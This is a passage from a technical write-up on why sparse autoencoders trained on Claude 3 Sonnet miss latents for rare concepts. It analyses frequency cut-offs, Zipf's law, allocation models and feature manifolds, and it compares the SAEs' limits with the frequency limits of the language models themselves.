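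Requiring a space on both sides also causes undercounting, because the search misses plurals, which are common for animals and vegetables, and names followed by a comma or a full stop. It also misses names in other languages and references that don't use the name. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models learn from their training text, gives an idea of how much this could matter. It finds 400 million entity mentions in 3.6 billion tokens, using hyperlinks, software that links names to entities, and software that works out what words like "she" or "the city" refer to. The hyperlinks and linked names account for at most 318 million of these, so at least a fifth of the mentions are found only by working out what such words refer to.

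Because of these errors, the evidence that the cut-off is inversely proportional to N is stronger than the evidence that the constant is close to 1. If the search missed the same share of mentions for every concept, all three curves would shift by the same factor and still coincide after rescaling, but the cut-off's position relative to 1/N would be wrong. Suppose the true cut-off for the largest SAE were 200 mentions per billion tokens and the search found a third of them. The measured cut-off would be 67, slightly below 1/N (83 per billion), as reported, but the true cut-off would be more than twice 1/N. Counting the tokens each name covers, instead of its occurrences, would also move the cut-off.

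### Counting the live latents

N depends on the 10-million-token sample used to separate live latents from dead ones. A concept mentioned 83 times per billion tokens occurs 0.83 times in such a sample on average. A latent that fired once per mention and never otherwise would have a 44% chance of not firing in the sample and being counted as dead. For a concept with frequency 1/N, this chance is about 3% in the SAE with 4 million latents and negligible in the smallest SAE.

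So the count of 12 million may be too low, while the counts for the other two SAEs should be about right. A higher count would move the largest SAE's curve to the right after rescaling, and the three curves would line up less closely. The error could be small, since many latents fire on several tokens per mention and on some unrelated text, which makes them more likely to fire at least once. Repeating the count with a billion tokens would show whether 12 million is too low.

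### What counts as a dedicated latent?

A rater has to decide whether an explanation is mainly about the concept. A stricter rater would find fewer dedicated latents, which would raise the cut-off. As with the search, a rater who was equally strict about every SAE would shift all the curves without separating them much.

The procedure can also miss latents. Up to about 300 latents are active on a typical token, but the rater sees explanations for only five. The test therefore misses a dedicated latent that ranks below those five or fires on an earlier part of the name. Such misses must be uncommon for well-known elements, because nearly all of those passed. They could be more common for rare names, which tokenizers tend to break into more pieces. If so, the test overestimates the cut-off.

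In other ways the test is lenient. A latent for only a subset of the concept can pass, so a concept that the SAE has split among several narrow latents still counts as covered. The latent also has to fire on only one prompt, which usually names the concept, and it may not fire on other text about the concept. In Anthropic's later test, for example, the brain sciences latent didn't fire on most of the relevant passages. "Has a dedicated latent" therefore means only that some latent with a suitable explanation fires strongly on the concept's name.

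Even a concept much rarer than the cut-off for having its own latent may be present in the SAE's reconstruction, because several latents can specify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. If both are active, the city must be New York.

### Which concepts and which model?

All four categories consist of concrete things with one-word names. Many latents respond to something else, such as a topic, a tone or a pattern in computer code, and no one knows whether the same cut-off applies to them. This would be hard to test because such concepts are difficult to count, and hard even to list without looking at the latents first.

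The number of concepts also limits how precisely the cut-off can be estimated. If 30 concepts in a category lie close to the cut-off, the share with a latent is uncertain by about 9 percentage points. With β = 1, this makes the category's estimated cut-off uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. Pooling the categories would reduce the error.

All three SAEs come from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and use the same sparsity penalty. They differ in size and training length, so we can't tell from the experiment how the cut-off would change with L0 if the number of live latents stayed the same. The experiment is also observational, and common elements differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Writers mention common elements in more varied contexts, and language models know more about them.

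### Follow-up work

Later papers mostly take the effect of frequency for granted. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gives SAEs' neglect of rare concepts as a reason to train them on text from a single field. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that one SAE design may appear better than another only because its training data covered the tested concepts better.

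Peng and colleagues come closest to a follow-up. They looked for latents that pick out the countries and continents of cities, and biological groups from kingdoms down to genera, as well as the first letters of words. Larger SAEs generally did better at every level, but Peng and colleagues don't relate this to how often each category occurs in text.

Peng and colleagues measured how well a latent's frequency predicts whether it recurs in larger SAEs. When a random latent with a match in every larger SAE was compared with a random latent without one, the first was more common 80% to 92% of the time in SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Chance would give 50%. The link was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Latents that were common in two different training sets were also more likely to appear in SAEs trained on either set. These results fit the idea that an SAE covers common concepts first, but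 they don't measure a cut-off because they start from existing latents. Measuring one requires starting from a list of concepts and checking which ones have no latent.

*Position* describes an SAE with 1,000 latents trained on 400,000 artificial features, all known in advance and arranged in 50,000 groups of very unequal frequency. Latents that fired more often were more similar to their counterparts in another run, and the rarest features may be learned inconsistently or not at all. This agrees with the result for Sonnet only in direction, because there were 400 features for every latent, so most features could not have had their own latent whatever their frequencies.

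An example from image data shows how hard it is to establish that a single latent is missing because its concept is rare. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on vision models' outputs for bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes. For each attribute, they searched for up to three latents that together fired on the photographs showing it. The search failed for purple underparts in an SAE with 256 latents. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the attribute is too rare in the photographs for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

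That may be right, but the SAE had fewer latents than there were attributes, so some attributes could not get their own latent. Each photograph also activated 32 of the 256 latents, so the average latent fired on an eighth of all photographs and was probably quite general. Another attribute, orange upperparts, partly failed because the latents responded to orange birds regardless of which part was orange. The same could have happened with purple underparts.

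As a control, Klotz and colleagues also applied their matching procedure to untrained SAEs. Scores rose with the number of latents, because a larger set contains more accidental matches. The Sonnet experiment is less exposed to this problem because the rater gets five explanations regardless of the SAE's size. A replication would still benefit from running the whole procedure on an untrained SAE, which would show how often a rater accepts an explanation by accident.

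A replication can now count concepts in the training text itself instead of a stand-in. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo-2-13B, an open language model, and finds a Zipfian distribution with a long tail. It also varies how often entities occur in training data to see how this affects what a model learns. Varying concept frequency in the same way for SAEs would test whether frequency itself causes a concept to get a latent.

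*LMEnt* would allow a larger test. It includes language models with up to a billion parameters, and mention counts for more than 7 million entities in the 3.6 billion tokens of text that trained them. For an SAE with a million live latents, a frequency of 1/N corresponds to 3,600 mentions in that text. The average entity has fewer than 60, so by the same rule an SAE would need more than 60 million live latents to have one for it.

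## Why would the cut-off lie near one over the number of live latents?

A simple model explains much of the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found. If training assigns latents to the most common features, and feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, then the cut-off frequency is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. The model doesn't explain why the cut-off is so close to 1/N, because with a realistic L0 it implies that the rarest latent fires at a frequency of about 18/N. SAEs also miss rare features in artificial data even when they have enough latents for all of them, so a shortage of latents can't be the only limit on which features they learn.

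### The allocation model

Michaud and colleagues adapted the model from research on why larger language models perform better. It describes how an SAE divides a fixed number of latents among features. It assumes that each latent fires only when one particular feature is active, that the latent's output direction lies within that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are at right angles. Feature i is the i-th most common feature, pᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active, and nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it.

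1. Split the loss by feature. Because the subspaces are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared error on a token equal to the sum of the squared errors on its active features. The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents, so it splits in the same way. The average loss is therefore p₁ℓ(n₁) + p₂ℓ(n₂) + …, where ℓ(n) is the average loss on an active feature that has n latents.
2. Suppose that every feature is discrete, meaning that it is a single direction. One latent can represent it, and a second adds nothing. Giving feature i a latent lowers the average loss by pᵢg, where g = ℓ(0) − ℓ(1).
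3. If g is the same for all features, the loss is lowest when the N most common features have one latent each and the rest have none.
4. The cut-off is then the frequency of the feature at rank N. If pᵢ = C/i^(1+a), the cut-off is C/N^(1+a). The features' rank exponent s is 1 + a, so Zipf's law means a = 0 and a cut-off of C/N.
5. Add up the loss from features that have no latent. If a is above 0, the frequencies beyond rank N add up to about C/(aN^a), so this part of the loss falls in proportion to N^(−a).

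Under Zipf's law itself, the sum in the last step would be infinite if the list of features were endless. With a finite number of features M, the remaining loss is gC × ln(M/N), so each tenfold increase in latents removes the same amount of loss.

Real SAEs break these assumptions. Features in superposition aren't all at right angles, and after absorption one latent represents parts of two features. The model also predicts a sharp cut-off, while the measured one is gradual. Unequal values of g would make the predicted cut-off more gradual, because features should then get latents in order of pᵢ × gᵢ instead of frequency alone. A feature that is twice as strong when active causes about four times the squared error if the SAE misses it, so it would get a latent at a quarter of the frequency.

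### Does the cut-off fall in proportion to 1/N?

The model predicts that N times the cut-off equals C/N^a. This product stays the same as the SAE grows only if a is 0. The measured curves for the three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet nearly coincided after rescaling by N, so one can ask which exponents would allow that. The largest SAE has about 12 times as many live latents as the smallest, which gives the following shifts:

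| Rank exponent of the features (s) | Rescaled cut-off in the largest SAE, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.89 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 1.40 | 0.37 |

An exponent of 1.4 would separate the curves by a factor of almost three, which should be visible even with a few hundred concepts, but an exponent of 1.07 would be hard to tell from 1. So if the allocation model is right, the overlap is evidence that feature frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law between ranks of about 1 million and 12 million. The model also shows how Zipf's law could produce the pattern, as Templeton and colleagues speculated.

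### Why is the constant close to 1?

The constant C is a separate matter, and Zipf's law doesn't fix it. For a rough check, suppose that the 12 million live latents of the largest SAE follow Zipf's law with an L0 of 300. Then

C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,000,000) = 300.

The sum in brackets is 16.9, so C is 17.8 and the rarest latent fires on 1.5 tokens in a million. One over 12 million is 0.083 in a million, which is 18 times lower. This is only an illustration, because it gives the top latents impossible frequencies above 1 and because 300 is an upper limit on L0, not a measured value. A shift of 22, just enough to keep the top latent's frequency below 1, raises the factor from 18 to 23. An L0 of 150 would halve the original factor to 9.

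If concept frequencies added up to 1, as word frequencies do, C would be at most 1/16.9, or about 0.06, and the cut-off would lie far below 1/N. So the constant depends on what is counted, and the model alone doesn't imply a value near 1. That value has to come from how latent firings relate to counted mentions, or from a frequency curve that isn't Zipfian.

Part of the gap could be because a latent fires several times for each counted mention. Templeton and colleagues note that many of their country latents fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. Many latents also fire weakly on unrelated text. If a latent fired six times for every mention, and the search for names between spaces found only a third of the mentions, these would together account for a factor of 18. Both numbers are plausible, but no one has measured them for the concepts in the experiment.

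A steeper frequency curve could also close the gap. With a shift large enough to keep the top latent's frequency at 1, a power law with s of about 1.4 would give the rarest of 12 million latents a frequency of roughly 1/N. But if features had that exponent at all ranks, the three rescaled curves would not overlap. The curve would have to be steep before rank 1 million and have a slope near −1 after that.

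A lognormal distribution explains this cut-off more easily. With a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm and an L0 of 300, about 3% of latents would fire on fewer than one token in N. This holds for any N, because at a fixed L0 the mean frequency is L0/N and the whole distribution shifts with it. A cut-off proportional to 1/N therefore requires only that the distribution keep its shape as the SAE grows, even if it doesn't follow Zipf's law. For that to happen, existing latents would have to fire less often in larger SAEs, and splitting does have this effect. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

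### Other limits on what an SAE learns

The allocation model covers only competition for a limited number of latents. A rare concept could also lack a latent because the training text has too few examples of it, or because a latent for it would reduce the loss too little to be worthwhile.

| What is scarce | Where the cut-off lies | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | At the frequency of the feature at rank N | More live latents |
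| Examples | At m/T, if learning takes m examples and training uses T tokens | More training text |
| Savings | Where the saving equals the cost of stray firings | A smaller penalty or a more accurate encoder |

Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text must grow in proportion to N. A limit on examples could therefore produce the same 1/N cut-off as competition if researchers trained larger SAEs on proportionally more text. In their scaling tests, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with computation than the best number of training steps did. If all three SAEs had followed that trend, the cut-off set by a limit on examples would have fallen slightly more slowly than 1/N, and the difference might be hard to notice.

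Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much text an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and looked for each latent's counterpart in a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a pair as a close match if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the share of close matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't mean the individual latents have converged.

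These results probably reflect the length of training more than the rarity of concepts. The SAEs had an L0 of at least 80, so an average latent would fire more than 24,000 times in 5 million tokens, which is plenty of examples. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps the same, but also that they used each activation once in batches of 2,048, which would mean about 2,400 batches for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. They also don't break down the matches by firing frequency.

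The number of examples an SAE needs depends on how it learns from them. In ordinary gradient descent, a latent that fires a thousandth as often as another learns about a thousandth as fast. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a different update rule can remove this difference. The rule rescales each update by how active the latents are expected to be, which gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. The paper's model also replaces the encoder with an iterative search for the best set of active latents. With 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and about 6 million training tokens, it matched the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion tokens, at detecting concepts with single latents.

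However, no update rule can help with a concept that never appears. A concept that occurs 83 times per billion tokens has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 6 million tokens. The concepts in such detection tests must be far more common than that.

**Savings.** One might expect the sparsity penalty to rule out latents for rare concepts, but it mostly doesn't depend on frequency. Take a feature with strength v on a token where it is active. Without a latent, the squared error is v². With a latent of activation f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2. The saving is then

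v² − (λv − λ²/4) = (v − λ/2)².

Both the error and the penalty arise only when the feature is active, so the average saving is the feature's frequency times (v − λ/2)². This saving is small for a rare feature but never negative. If v is below λ/2, the best activation is zero and the feature gets no latent, no matter how common it is. This can happen when other latents already reconstruct most of a concept. For example, latents for large non-capital cities and for New York state may together leave so little error on New York City that a latent for it would add more penalty than the error it removes.

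Frequency matters once the latent also fires where it shouldn't. Suppose λ is 2 and v is 5, so each correct firing lowers the loss by 16. A stray firing with a strength of 1 raises the loss by 3, because it adds 1 to the squared error and 2 to the penalty. With six stray firings for each correct one, the increase would be 18 and the latent would make the loss worse overall. If the encoder produces stray firings at some fixed rate, the latents for rare concepts will be the first to have too few correct firings to make up for them. But the number of correct firings needed doesn't depend on how many latents there are. The three SAEs on Sonnet used the same penalty, and their cut-off still moved by a factor of about 12, so this effect can't be the main reason for the cut-off's position.

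### Is N a cause or a result?

In the allocation model, no latent stays unused while a feature lacks one. Yet in the largest SAE on Sonnet, more than 21 million latents, nearly two thirds of the dictionary, were dead while about 40% of the London boroughs still lacked latents. Competition between latents therefore can't explain the missing boroughs. It is a better explanation for features missing from the smallest SAE, where only 2% of latents were dead.

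The cut-off could instead determine the number of live latents. Suppose the amount of training, not the number of latents, determines the frequency q of the rarest concept an SAE can learn. Under Zipf's law, C/q concepts have frequency q or higher. If each of these gets one latent and the remaining latents die, the number of live latents is N = C/q. The cut-off is then C/N, as in the allocation model. This would also explain why the pattern holds for live latents but not for the total number of latents.

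If competition sets the cut-off, reviving dead latents should lower it in proportion, whereas if training sets it, revived latents would split common features or duplicate existing latents without moving the cut-off. Some dead latents probably have nothing to do with rare concepts. Chaudhry and colleagues varied how much the directions of 1,024 artificial features overlapped while keeping the number of active features the same. Few latents died when the overlap was small, but when it was heavy, TopK SAEs lost more than 95% of their latents at typical sparsity levels.

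### When one feature uses many latents

Some features lie on a curve or surface rather than along a single direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found colours arranged on a curved surface in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can keep lowering its error on such a feature manifold by adding more latents, each covering a small region. Those latents are then unavailable for rarer features.

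Michaud and colleagues include this case by letting the loss on a feature fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−γ), as it gets more latents. (They write α and β for the exponents called a and γ here.) The best division of latents follows from a standard argument:

1. At the best division, moving one latent from any feature to another gains nothing. The marginal saving, which is proportional to pᵢ/nᵢ^(1+γ), must therefore be the same for every feature.
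2. Solving for nᵢ shows that the number of latents is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+γ)). Common features get more latents, but less than in proportion to their frequency.
3. The last feature to get a latent is the one for which this formula gives about one.
4. If γ is larger than a, common features soon stop benefiting and most new latents go to new features. If γ is smaller than a, the common features absorb a fixed share of all new latents, however many there are.

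| | a smaller than γ | a larger than γ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features found | Proportional to N | Proportional to N^((1+γ)/(1+a)) |
| Loss | Proportional to N^(−a) | Proportional to N^(−γ) |
| Cut-off frequency | Proportional to N^(−(1+a)) | Proportional to N^(−(1+γ)) |

Michaud and colleagues call the case in the right-hand column pathological. With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features.

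The last row of the table follows from the same formulas and makes it hard to infer the regime from the cut-off. If γ is 0.05, the cut-off in the pathological case is proportional to N^(−1.05), which is almost 1/N whatever the features' own exponent is. The three rescaled curves for Sonnet would then differ by only about 12%, so their overlap is evidence for Zipf's law only if SAEs are not in the pathological regime.

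Firing frequencies offer a better test. If each latent covers its own region of a manifold, its frequency is roughly pᵢ/nᵢ, which is proportional to pᵢ^(γ/(1+γ)). With γ = 0.05, features whose frequencies differ by a factor of a million would have latents whose frequencies differ by less than a factor of two. The frequencies of real latents differ by factors of thousands, so most latents probably don't cover manifolds in this way. The argument would fail if many of a feature's latents fired together each time the feature was active, because each would then fire more often than pᵢ/nᵢ.

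### Which regime are real SAEs in?

The answer depends on whether a is larger than γ. Michaud and colleagues estimated a at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the slopes of two Gemma Scope SAEs, but converting those slopes correctly gives −0.26 and −0.43. A negative a is always smaller than γ, so both SAEs would be in the harmless regime. This supports their tentative view that real SAEs are probably not pathological. But the conversion assumes that each latent matches one feature, which would not hold if there were absorption or manifolds.

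They also consider a more speculative estimate. If features are the units that language models acquire as they grow, *a* should equal the exponent that describes how a language model's loss falls with its size. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. The lower value gives an *s* of 1.07, which would fit the Sonnet cut-offs well.

The model predicts that an SAE's loss is proportional to N^(−a) in the harmless regime, but the exponent measured from real SAEs reflects more than frequency. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted it separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, and found that it varied with the geometry of the activations. In 150 artificial datasets, the number of dimensions of a manifold governed how fast the error fell as SAEs grew, and its curvature governed the error that remained in the largest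 SAE. The exponents for Gemma are rough, because most layers have SAEs of only two common widths. But all the layers process the same text, so differences between them can't come from how often concepts occur in it.

The other exponent, γ, depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres and measured a γ of about 0.05 for those with six to eight dimensions, with the error still falling at 10,000 latents. But on a sphere's surface, the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, which seems more realistic, the error stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Further latents would then go to other features. If all features were like this, the number of features covered would still be proportional to N, but smaller. For example, if every feature had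 two dimensions and took four latents, N latents would cover N/4 features, and under Zipf's law the cut-off would be four times as high.

They also looked for tightly packed latents in real SAEs. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, neighbouring latents should have nearly identical output directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they checked further, those neighbours were dead.

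Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs don't reliably represent manifolds with as few latents as the two-latents-per-dimension result suggests. On artificial manifolds, SAEs with four active latents per input came closest to representing each manifold with a small fixed group. SAEs with fewer active latents broke the manifolds into unrelated pieces, and in those with more, many redundant latents fired at each point. In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of local and redundant latents. Manifolds may therefore take up more latents than the minimum without taking up most of the dictionary.

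### Rare features in artificial data

Artificial data can show whether an SAE with enough latents for every feature still misses the rare ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 features. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, with equal numbers of features in each tenfold band, so they did not follow Zipf's law. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

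If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43% of features, its cut-off would be about 0.0009, or three times 1/N. The cut-off for an SAE that recovered the top 8% would be about 90 times 1/N. So the constant near 1 in the Sonnet experiment isn't a general property of SAEs. Under the same assumption, the 57% of features that TopK missed would account for only 1.4% of all feature activity, so rare features matter little to the loss.

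Overlap between features can also keep an SAE from recovering them, even without a long tail. In a second data set, Korznikov and colleagues gave all features the same frequency but packed 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions, which makes them overlap. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three types of SAE recovered almost none.

Choi and colleagues varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288, in 768 dimensions, and the Zipf exponent of their frequencies from 0 to 1. Existing SAEs recovered features well when there were few of them and their frequencies were similar, but did much worse as either the number of features or the exponent rose. With the same training data and number of latents, a method that searches for the best latents for each input, instead of relying on an encoder, recovered nearly all the features in all 16 combinations. In the hardest case, the rarest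 feature should occur about 500 times in the million training examples, which was evidently enough. The encoder seems to be what limits the SAEs there, since better inference recovered the features without more latents or examples.

*SynthSAEBench* tests the opposite case, in which latents are scarce. Its standard version has 16,384 features with Zipfian frequencies, and the recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents. According to the allocation model, the latents should match the 4,096 most common features and no others. Instead, they tend to blend features, especially correlated ones, because a latent that includes part of a missing feature can reduce the error on both. The best SAE reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features that its latents matched best. Simple classifiers trained directly on the 4,096 most common features scored 0.97, so the information was available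 in the activations. A feature below the cut-off can therefore be partly included in the latents of more common features, which makes those latents less specific.

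## Is the cut-off set by the language model or by the autoencoder?

A rare concept can lack a latent because the language model never formed a feature for it, or because the SAE missed a feature that the model has. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which explained the concepts missing from their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the SAEs on a mix of text very similar to Sonnet's training text, so a concept that is rare in one is also rare in the other. Most of the evidence suggests that the SAE sets the cut-off they measured. Language models seem to have a limit too, but probably at much lower frequencies.

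### One model with three cut-offs

The three Sonnet SAEs read the same layer of the same model, yet the largest has latents for concepts about 12 times rarer than the smallest does. For example, the two larger SAEs have a group of latents for earthquakes, while none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seem related to them. The larger SAEs couldn't have latents for such concepts if Sonnet had no features for them, so the model can't set the cut-off for the smaller SAEs.

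If Sonnet's own features ran out below some frequency, that frequency would be the same whatever the size of the SAE. If it were 300 mentions per billion tokens, for instance, the largest SAE's cut-off would be at about 300 instead of slightly below 83. After rescaling by the number of live latents, its curve would be off by a factor of more than 3.6. The three rescaled curves nearly coincide, so there is no sign of such a limit down to about 80 mentions per billion tokens.

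The largest SAE has no latent for roughly 13 of London's 32 boroughs, although Sonnet can list all 32 and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model contains many more features than they found.

That conclusion assumes that Sonnet has a feature for each borough it has learned about, and that the feature appears in the one layer the SAEs cover. Sonnet might instead represent some boroughs more clearly in other layers, or through combinations of more general features.

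### Coffee shops and dark matter

Chris Olah of Anthropic extends the argument to much rarer concepts. The largest SAE has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumes each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE has. Claude can also say who Olah is, though the SAE is far from having a latent for someone so rarely mentioned. There may also be features for memorised passages of text, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

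Olah compares these features to dark matter and the SAE to a telescope. Better SAEs could reveal rarer features, just as better telescopes reveal fainter stars. But most of a network's features might stay too rare to observe unless SAEs, or methods like them, become orders of magnitude more efficient.

An SAE with a hundred times as many live latents would have about 1.2 billion of them, and by the earlier rule its cut-off would be near 0.8 mentions per billion tokens. If the concept at rank r has a frequency of 1/r, the frequencies of the concepts between ranks 12 million and 1.2 billion add up to ln 100, or about 4.6. An average token would then involve four or five of these very rare concepts. That seems high if each concept's feature is active only on its name, but more plausible if the feature stays active throughout a passage about the concept, such as a shop or a person.

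The inference that a concept the model knows has its own feature is weak, because several general latents can specify a concept together, as in the New York City example. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom distinguish local codes, in which a concept has its own unit, from compositional codes, in which a combination of units represents it. Suppose a city has 40 neighbourhoods with 100 businesses each. A local code needs 4,000 features for the businesses, while a compositional code might need only 40 for the neighbourhoods and a few dozen for traits such as business type, street and price.

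Composition works less well for things that differ mainly in name. Latents for "London", "suburb" and "north" would not distinguish Barnet from Enfield, because they are neighbouring boroughs on the northern edge of London, but latents for pieces of their names might. The model could also look up a fact about a coffee shop from the words in its name without first forming a feature for the shop.

One could test this by replacing Sonnet's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and asking about boroughs that have no latent. If Sonnet still answered correctly, the other latents would together be carrying the information. If it failed only on boroughs without a latent, the missing information would be in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The Sonnet SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% is unexplained and could include this information.

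*Domain-specific SAEs*, a blog post on training SAEs for particular subjects, credits Lucius Bushnaq with the point that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can represent. So even if a model had features for individual coffee shops, it could have only a limited number of them. Training text presumably limits them too, since a model can't learn about a shop that no one has written about.

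### How often must a model meet a fact?

The best evidence for a frequency limit in the model concerns facts rather than single concepts. Researchers tested whether three open language models (OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J) compute 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in a simple, linear way.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let s be the activation vector at "France" in a middle layer, and o the vector from which the model produces "Paris". Many non-linear steps lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces them with one matrix and a constant vector:

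o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over a few example countries. The vector b is an average offset, and β is a scaling factor. If the same W, b and β give the right capitals for other countries, the relation is approximately linear in the model.

A stricter test uses the formula in reverse. To change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", one subtracts the o vector for Paris from the o vector for Rome, multiplies the difference by an approximate inverse of W, and adds the result to s. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended.

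This score correlates strongly with how often subjects and objects appear together in the training text (0.82). The correlation is weaker for how often the subjects appear (0.66) or the objects (0.59), so mentions of France and Paris together matter more than mentions of either. Average scores rose above 0.9 at these levels:

| Model | Co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
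| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Some relations had linear representations at lower counts, so these thresholds are where such representations become reliable, not the minimum needed. Model size also seems to matter, because the smaller of the two OLMo models needed more than twice as many co-occurrences.

The researchers also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and the link with frequency held at every stage. The number of times a pair has appeared in training so far seems to matter, rather than how far training has progressed.

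This evidence is observational, like the evidence for the SAE cut-off. Common relations may be easier to learn for reasons other than their frequency, and the models' accuracy on a relation also correlates strongly with how linear it is.

### Comparing the two limits

OLMo-7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,998 co-occurrences amount to about 1 per billion tokens. The largest Sonnet SAE has a cut-off slightly below 83 mentions per billion. On this comparison, the model's limit is about 80 times lower than the SAE's and also happens to be close to the 0.8 per billion that Olah's argument implies.

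The gap is only a rough guide, because the two numbers measure different things. A pair of names is rarer than either name alone. If one in ten mentions of a city comes with its country, a pair that occurs once per billion tokens involves a city that occurs ten times per billion, and the gap shrinks to about eightfold. Requiring an average causality score of 0.9 is also stricter than requiring a 50% chance of having a latent, and a looser requirement would lower the model's threshold. Finally, a linear formula for capitals isn't the same as a direction for each city, and Sonnet may differ from OLMo.

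The two limits should also behave differently as training continues. If a model needs a fixed number of examples, its limit as a share of training tokens halves when the length of training doubles. One OLMo-7B checkpoint had trained on only 41 billion tokens, so the same 1,998 co-occurrences would be 49 per billion, not far from the Sonnet SAE's cut-off. In a lightly trained model, the model's own limit could therefore keep rare concepts from getting latents.

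SAEs usually train on far less text than the models they describe. The Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on their width, at most 1/125 of what OLMo-7B trained on. A concept that occurs 83 times per billion tokens would appear about 1,300 times in 16 billion tokens and 166,000 times in 2 trillion. So even if a model and an SAE needed equally many examples to learn a concept, some concepts would be common enough for the model to learn but too rare for the SAE.

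### Watching features form

Two other studies vary how much text a model has trained on but train the SAEs or similar networks on the same text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but learn one set of latents shared by several checkpoints. Each latent has a separate output direction for each checkpoint, so one can see when in the model's training the latent starts to matter. The crosscoders for Pythia 1B, a small open model, had 16,384 latents and trained on 400 million tokens from the model's original training data.

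Some latents affected Pythia's subject-verb agreement only late in training. For one preposition latent, 99% of the combined effect across checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens came from the last checkpoint. Prepositions are among the most common words in English, so lack of exposure can't explain the delay. However, the model may have represented prepositions earlier without using them for subject-verb agreement.

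Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, all on the same text, which the models had not trained on. New latents appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of the models' training than afterwards. In the smaller model, 43% of the latents with the most widely spread firing at the end of that phase lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the least widely spread firing.

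This fits the idea that models form broad, common features first. But in the study, a latent counts as live only if it fires on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 tokens. That is 5 million firings per billion tokens, about 60,000 times the Sonnet cut-off, so the rare latents in question would all count as dead.

Neither study counts how often each concept occurs in the training text. They can show that a model's features change as it trains, but not whether a concept needs a certain number of mentions to get a feature.

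### Changing only the SAE's text

If the SAE sets the cut-off, adding text about a rare topic to its training data should produce new latents even though the language model stays the same. Anthropic tried this after finding that its largest Sonnet SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons. Before the change, the most relevant latents were about dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. After Anthropic added synthetic text on the topic to the training data, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another important one was about how viral particles spread.

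Sonnet's activations must already have distinguished these subjects, or the new SAE couldn't have learned latents for them. But the report doesn't give the amount of added text or the number of new latents, so we can't tell from it how far the cut-off moved.

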